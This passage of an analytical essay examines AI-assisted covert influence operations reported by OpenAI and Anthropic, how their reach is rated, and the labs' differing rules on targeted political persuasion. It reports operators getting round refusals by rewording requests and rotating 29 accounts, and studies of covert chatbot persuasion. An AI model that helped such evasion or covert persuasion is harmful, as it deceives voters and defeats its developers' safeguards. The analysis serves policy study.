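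The operators also ran the Social Research Center, the supposed think tank whose staff did not know they were working for Russians. They presented it as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. An invented leader, Mia Clark, gave the operation its name. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used this identity to hire researchers, pay them and direct their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research, and called the center the most complex front identity it had disrupted.

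AI contributed fairly little to this reach. The local staff wrote most of the center's material, and the operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to their superiors. It may have helped them with Spanish, since they also used it for translation and editing, but people were impersonating officials by email before chatbots existed. AI contributed most clearly to the forgeries. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Huo adds that AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work.

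The operators' reports to their superiors are unreliable evidence of success, because the operators exaggerated some results and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore had to check their claims against what appeared in public. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that the operators had used AI as a shortcut, like many office workers, and that this "helped get them caught".

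Dark Clark may have had an experienced organisation behind it. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the influence arm of the Wagner Group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, such as a false story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not establish that Politology ran the operation, but Anthropic linked the Central African radio operator to Politology. Lautman reports that All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude tied to a Politology coordinator in that country. If the same organisation was behind both campaigns, their reach probably owed a lot to people who had been paying journalists and cultivating local contacts since before chatbots were available.

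### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation relied more on AI, although it received the lower rating. Its operators invented seven journalists, wrote long articles under their names, and pitched the articles to editors. Most were about the war between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. It thought the campaign looked like the work of a company hired to run it, but could not identify the company or its client.

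Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) lists "Ervin B. Hoskins", "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison" among the invented authors. Most of their biographies placed them in the United States. Harrison's name had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, but the operation's articles kept appearing for months afterwards.

The outlets differed greatly in how much they vetted contributors. NBC News, which Huo cites, found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British publication. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but in a community section where, much as on social media, anyone can publish without prior staff review.

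One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that number is at best an upper limit on the audience, because most followers of a page will not see any given article. The stories drew few comments or reactions, and the social media comments the operators generated also attracted little notice. The Category Four rating is reasonable because independent publications ran the articles, but the articles may still have had few readers.

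Linvill thought AI was more than a shortcut here, because it helped the operators write English that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill thinks a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. This seems right to me as an account of how AI helped, though "legitimate outlets" covers a wide range. The whole operation depended on persuading an editor, and the model helped with that step.

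### When the audience is a few officials

Anthropic tied one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and it is a hard case for any scale based on spread. Its stated mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but also worked on much smaller audiences:

- A front organisation copied the identity of a real Swiss body and published human rights reports that the state had written.
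- Claude helped ghost-write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE.
- The operator compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

Anthropic put the operation in Category Three because it ran across several social media platforms, and said a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or policy impact. The rating is therefore based on the fake influencers, who were arguably the least important part of the operation. If a diplomat had changed position after hearing what sounded like an independent Sudanese witness, the operation could have achieved its aim by reaching only the people in one room.

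Anthropic's account does not make clear whether anyone heard the testimony. Its summary of trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but Anthropic says in the case study that it cannot confirm whether any of it reached its intended audience.

A 2026 paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, argues that Nimmo's Breakout Scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for others. A better assessment of the UAE case would cover who received the material, whether they knew its source and what they did next. Those questions are harder to answer from public evidence, which is largely why the scale leaves them out.

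### Reach and changed opinions

Even a perfect measure of reach would not show whether anyone changed their mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale's ability to work without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour as an advantage. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), by contrast, argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. By that standard, none of the ratings measures influence. The Polish politician's remark, for example, fitted a long-standing dispute about Bandera, and a politician with those views might have said something similar anyway.

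*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, PNAS Nexus, 2025) comes closest to a test on a real operation. It compares articles that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after it started using generative AI. After adopting AI, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment where people read articles from both periods, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

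The site increased its output without an apparent loss of persuasiveness, which is a gain for a propagandist. But researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have found the site on their own. It also doesn't show whether any effect would have lasted. The before-and-after comparison of output can't rule out that the site's owners expanded it for other reasons at the same time.

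### Labs as judges of their own products

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the harm done with products they sell. A low rating suggests that the product did little damage, and the company giving the rating would suffer if the damage were large. The person who invented the scale OpenAI uses also works at OpenAI.

The June 2026 report raises a further problem, because OpenAI had a direct interest in its subject. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators posed as Americans and blamed data centers, which OpenAI needs, for rising electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators criticised American trade and technology policy, and OpenAI connected them to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's models had not written those posts, and the company inferred the link from how the accounts reposted and quoted the same material.

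OpenAI called the targeting of itself and of data centers significant, but found that most posts in "Tech and Tariffs" had little or no engagement. Many Americans object to data centers for their own reasons, and a company could use a small foreign campaign to make them look like dupes. OpenAI did acknowledge that the operators were exploiting sincere concerns, and Nimmo and a colleague said at an OpenAI event that their team investigates deception and does not try to suppress legitimate debate. The low rating also gives readers little reason to think that China created the opposition.

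Outside evidence makes it harder to dismiss the labs' findings as self-serving. Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner and the Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI used Anthropic's report on an influence-as-a-service network to connect that network to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. X appears to have suspended accounts in the "Tech and Tariffs" network independently of OpenAI's assessment. Brandt confirmed that experts listed by the Burke Institute had never heard of it. Journalists and governments had responded to Dark Clark's hoaxes before OpenAI named the operation.

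These checks mostly confirm that the operations existed and what they published. They are weaker evidence that the labs put each operation in the right category, though outsiders can use the published definitions to argue for a different one.

The high ratings are also some evidence that the labs aren't playing down misuse, since a company trying to do so would have had good reason not to publish a Five. Still, OpenAI said alongside its ratings that both operations resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. That explanation attributes most of their reach to the operators' older methods. Linvill's comments support it for Dark Clark but not entirely for Bogus Bylines, where ChatGPT helped invented journalists get published.

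## What the reports imply for rules on targeted political persuasion

The operators in the labs' threat reports broke the rules mainly by hiding who they were. The reports therefore don't settle what a chatbot should do when an honest campaign, under its own name, asks for a message aimed at young renters or retired farmers. OpenAI and Anthropic have investigated similar operations, but they now have different rules for such requests.

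### Four separate properties

A political message is persuasive if it aims to change what people think or do, and targeted if someone wrote it for a particular person or group. It is deceptive about its source if it misleads readers about who sent it. It is coordinated through fake accounts if one sender uses several invented people to publish or endorse it, making a view look more common than it is.

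A newspaper editorial usually tries to persuade without targeting particular readers, hiding who wrote it or using fake accounts. A nurses' union that writes to its members to endorse a candidate is both persuading and targeting. The UAE operator aimed ghost-written testimony at a small UN audience and hid who wrote it, but didn't need fake accounts to do so. LKM Company, which slanted the same story in opposite directions for different readers, combined persuasion, targeting, hidden authorship and fake accounts. Whether a message is true is a separate question, because a sender who is open about their identity can still lie.

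Rules against deception and fake accounts would stop LKM and leave the nurses' union alone. A rule against targeting would stop both.

### What the labs allow

OpenAI bans "political campaigning", which its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce emails, texts or adverts for distribution, to work out which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages for particular segments of voters break the rule "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

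A campaign that is completely open about its identity can still break OpenAI's rule, because the rule covers scale, targeting and automation as well as deception. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

The Mozilla Foundation quoted an older version of OpenAI's rules that banned campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". OpenAI said at the time that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes a New York Times interview with Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules. Malfacini said campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". By November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* simply listed political campaigning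 alongside lobbying and election interference.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ruled out using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed a more specific rule from an earlier version, against targeted manipulation of political views. That rule allowed persuasive writing for a general audience but not writing that exploited the traits of a particular person or group.

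In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. That judgment covers the whole document, and the help page is a clearer guide to what campaigns may do.

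Usage rules have mattered more at OpenAI since April 2025, when the company stopped tracking persuasion under its main safety framework and left it largely to its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought the change was reasonable, and added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released.

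Anthropic started with a broader ban and has narrowed it twice. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited advocacy for any candidate, party or issue. In 2025 the company began to allow campaign content but kept its bans on deception and voter targeting. It said users had found the blanket rule too restrictive for policy research, civic education and political writing.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, no longer has a general rule against targeting. Rijo (2026) pointed out this change to marketers in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The policy's new section on deception bans fake personas, hidden sponsorship, networks of outlets that disguise a common source, and tools built for any of these. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company already prohibited this conduct, in rules scattered across several sections.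 The update cites the September threat report as a source of information on new patterns of misuse.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still restricts some kinds of targeting. Users may not secretly compile profiles of people to support a banned use, infer political opinions from biometric data, or use manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions. A party that openly sends one leaflet to pensioners and another to students seems to break none of these rules.

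Google's approach is closer to Anthropic's. The December 2024 version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the aim is to deceive, but has no separate rule on campaign messages or targeting.

| Lab | Open persuasion | Targeting | Hiding the source | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed if a person delivers it; banned at scale | Banned for campaign messages | Banned | Banned |
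| Anthropic | Allowed | No general ban since November 2026 | Banned | Banned |
| Google (December 2024) | No specific rule | No specific rule | Deceptive impersonation banned | Covered by rules on deception |

These private rules matter more in the United States because the law there does little to regulate targeted political persuasion. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* notes that in 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to issue binding rules on AI-generated content in campaign communications. Any new law from Congress would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects domestic political speech most strongly, while an AI company can refuse to write a leaflet that the government could not ban.

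### Operators who targeted particular people

The most systematic targeting in Anthropic's September report was in Malaysia. The operators used Claude to combine census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, into a system for profiling voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system focused on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. Anthropic linked the operation's platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it.

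The operators also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which republished stories from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the attribution removed. They invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. It is unclear how much of this voters saw, but Anthropic found no spread into genuine communities and no evidence that the operators won the contract they wanted from Malaysia's communications regulator.

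The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) targeted individuals. Its operators held conversations in a real activist's name, scraped more than 500 social media channels, and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. For wider audiences, they made AI avatars that looked like average Iranians and adapted Instagram posts to different groups. Early posts left out the MEK's name to seem neutral.

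At least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media, though Anthropic could not verify how much central control there was. A dissident in Iran who confides in a supposed friend takes a serious risk even if nobody's opinion changes, so much of the danger in this case has little to do with persuasion.

In Bangladesh, the person behind a script called "fake_news_3.py" wanted "hot and aggressive" stories that were simple enough for rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. The targeting was crude, mostly simple language, strong emotion and video instead of text. Because the intended viewers already supported the party, the stories were more likely to keep them loyal or angry than to convert anyone. Anthropic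 found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

The Kenyan operator barely targeted anyone. The tweets about the energy minister, and others claiming that the opposition coalition was breaking apart, would have suited almost any Kenyan interested in politics. The problem was that the tweets pretended to come from many different people. The operator reused the template word for word for retail brands. Anthropic says this fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to push a client's message.

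OpenAI and Anthropic can ban all four operations for deception, without any rule on targeting. They would probably disagree about a version of the Malaysian platform without the deception, in which a party openly hired the firm and sent each constituency a different message, without fake accounts or false claims. OpenAI's rule would prohibit this, while Anthropic's might allow it, depending on how the firm obtained and used the voter records.

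### The argument for restriction

The threat reports can support a rule like OpenAI's through this argument:

1. Covert operators want text tailored to particular groups.
2. A chatbot often cannot tell a covert operator from an honest campaign.
3. If chatbots refuse to write such text for anyone, covert operations become more expensive.
4. Therefore, chatbots should refuse to write it for anyone.

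Some operators, including those in Malaysia and the MEK-linked network, wanted targeted messages. But many others wanted translations, large numbers of posts or help with status reports. A ban on targeted messages would not have affected most of that work.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of influence operators, the rates fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

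These results show that Claude can usually recognise a request that is harmful on its face. They provide less evidence about requests such as one for a leaflet on fuel prices for rural voters, which a candidate and a foreign ministry could word the same way. Patterns across a whole account are more revealing, which favours investigating accounts over refusing individual requests.

The third premise is doubtful. When Claude refused the Malaysian operator's requests, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade limits and detection. Others can switch to a model that runs on their own computers. Refusals probably still slow operators down, but they may also push the more determined ones towards tools whose use will never appear in a threat report.

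A ban also has to work in practice. The Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to generate personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this at the time. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published guidelines. It found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's guidelines 79% of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both results come from models that OpenAI has since replaced, so current ones may refuse more consistently.

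Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on a judgement that hindering covert operators matters more than the loss to honest campaigns. Large parties can pay copywriters to adapt a message for each group, while a first-time council candidate might depend on a chatbot. OpenAI's ban on segmented messages arguably covers a Spanish flyer for a Spanish-speaking neighbourhood.

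Misuse is also rare compared with ordinary political use, so a broad filter would make many mistakes for every operator it stopped. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, and about 0.002% contained requests that violated its election policies. That is nearly 2,900 political conversations for each violation. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of the political conversations would make about 29 mistakes for each violation.

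A rule limited to targeted campaign messages would block far fewer people than a broader rule, because most people wanted information. That was still true on Election Day, when politics made up about 10% of US conversations and misuse was rare, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Some operators also worked outside the consumer app. The Bangladeshi operator connected a program directly to Claude, and the Malaysian operators used Claude Code.

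OpenAI justifies its rule on targeted political persuasion by saying that society needs time to adapt, a reason that would apply even if there were no covert operators. The threat reports aren't enough to judge whether that reason is good enough, because they contain almost nothing about honest campaigns.

### The argument for permission

The low reach ratings suggest an argument for the other side:

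1. Covert operators used chatbots to write tailored political text.
2. Their operations reached few people.
3. Therefore, tailored AI text does little harm.
4. Therefore, chatbots may write it for honest campaigns.

The second premise was true of most cases the labs published up to August 2026. Dark Clark and a few later cases are exceptions, but Dark Clark spread mainly through hoaxes, so it provides little evidence that tailored text is dangerous.

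The step from the second premise to the third is a bigger problem. Covert operators mostly lacked an audience, whereas a real campaign reaches voters through mailing lists, volunteers, paid advertising and press coverage of its candidate. If a chatbot makes a message slightly more persuasive, a fake account with 50 followers gains almost nothing, while a party that writes to two million voters may gain a lot.

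The third premise also depends on how much a message affects each reader, which experiments can measure but reach ratings don't. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can change what people do with their money as well as what they tell a researcher.

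In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

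The comparison is imperfect because the open conversation focused on the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. It also covers only one policy. Still, the larger effect came from open persuasion, which a rule against deception would not prevent. OpenAI's rule would forbid a campaign from offering voters a chatbot that was open about its purpose. Anthropic's would require the chatbot to disclose that it was an AI, but in this experiment openness did not prevent persuasion.

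All of these results concern how persuasive AI is in general. The evidence so far suggests that tailoring messages to the reader adds little. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected demographic and political details from 8,587 participants and had GPT-4 write messages in real time. Tailored messages moved opinion by about 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by about 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

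*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested tailoring in a much larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy increased it by as much as 27%. These two methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

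If these findings hold for newer models, a rule that singles out targeting would restrict one of the weaker ways to make AI persuasive, and a rule on accuracy would address more of the risk. But the experiments gave the models fairly basic facts about each person, and newer models might do better with detailed files like those the MEK-linked operators compiled. The experiments also compared different messages for the same readers, so they could not measure how much campaigns gain from choosing whom to contact, such as supporters who might not vote, which is part of the benefit of targeting.

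Targeting can also do harm without making any message more persuasive. A party could promise higher fuel taxes to city voters and lower ones to farmers, and neither group might find out what the other was told. A chatbot makes it easy to write both versions. A public archive of every version, like the libraries of political adverts that some platforms keep, would let journalists and opponents catch the contradiction, while campaigns could still use chatbots to write to different groups.
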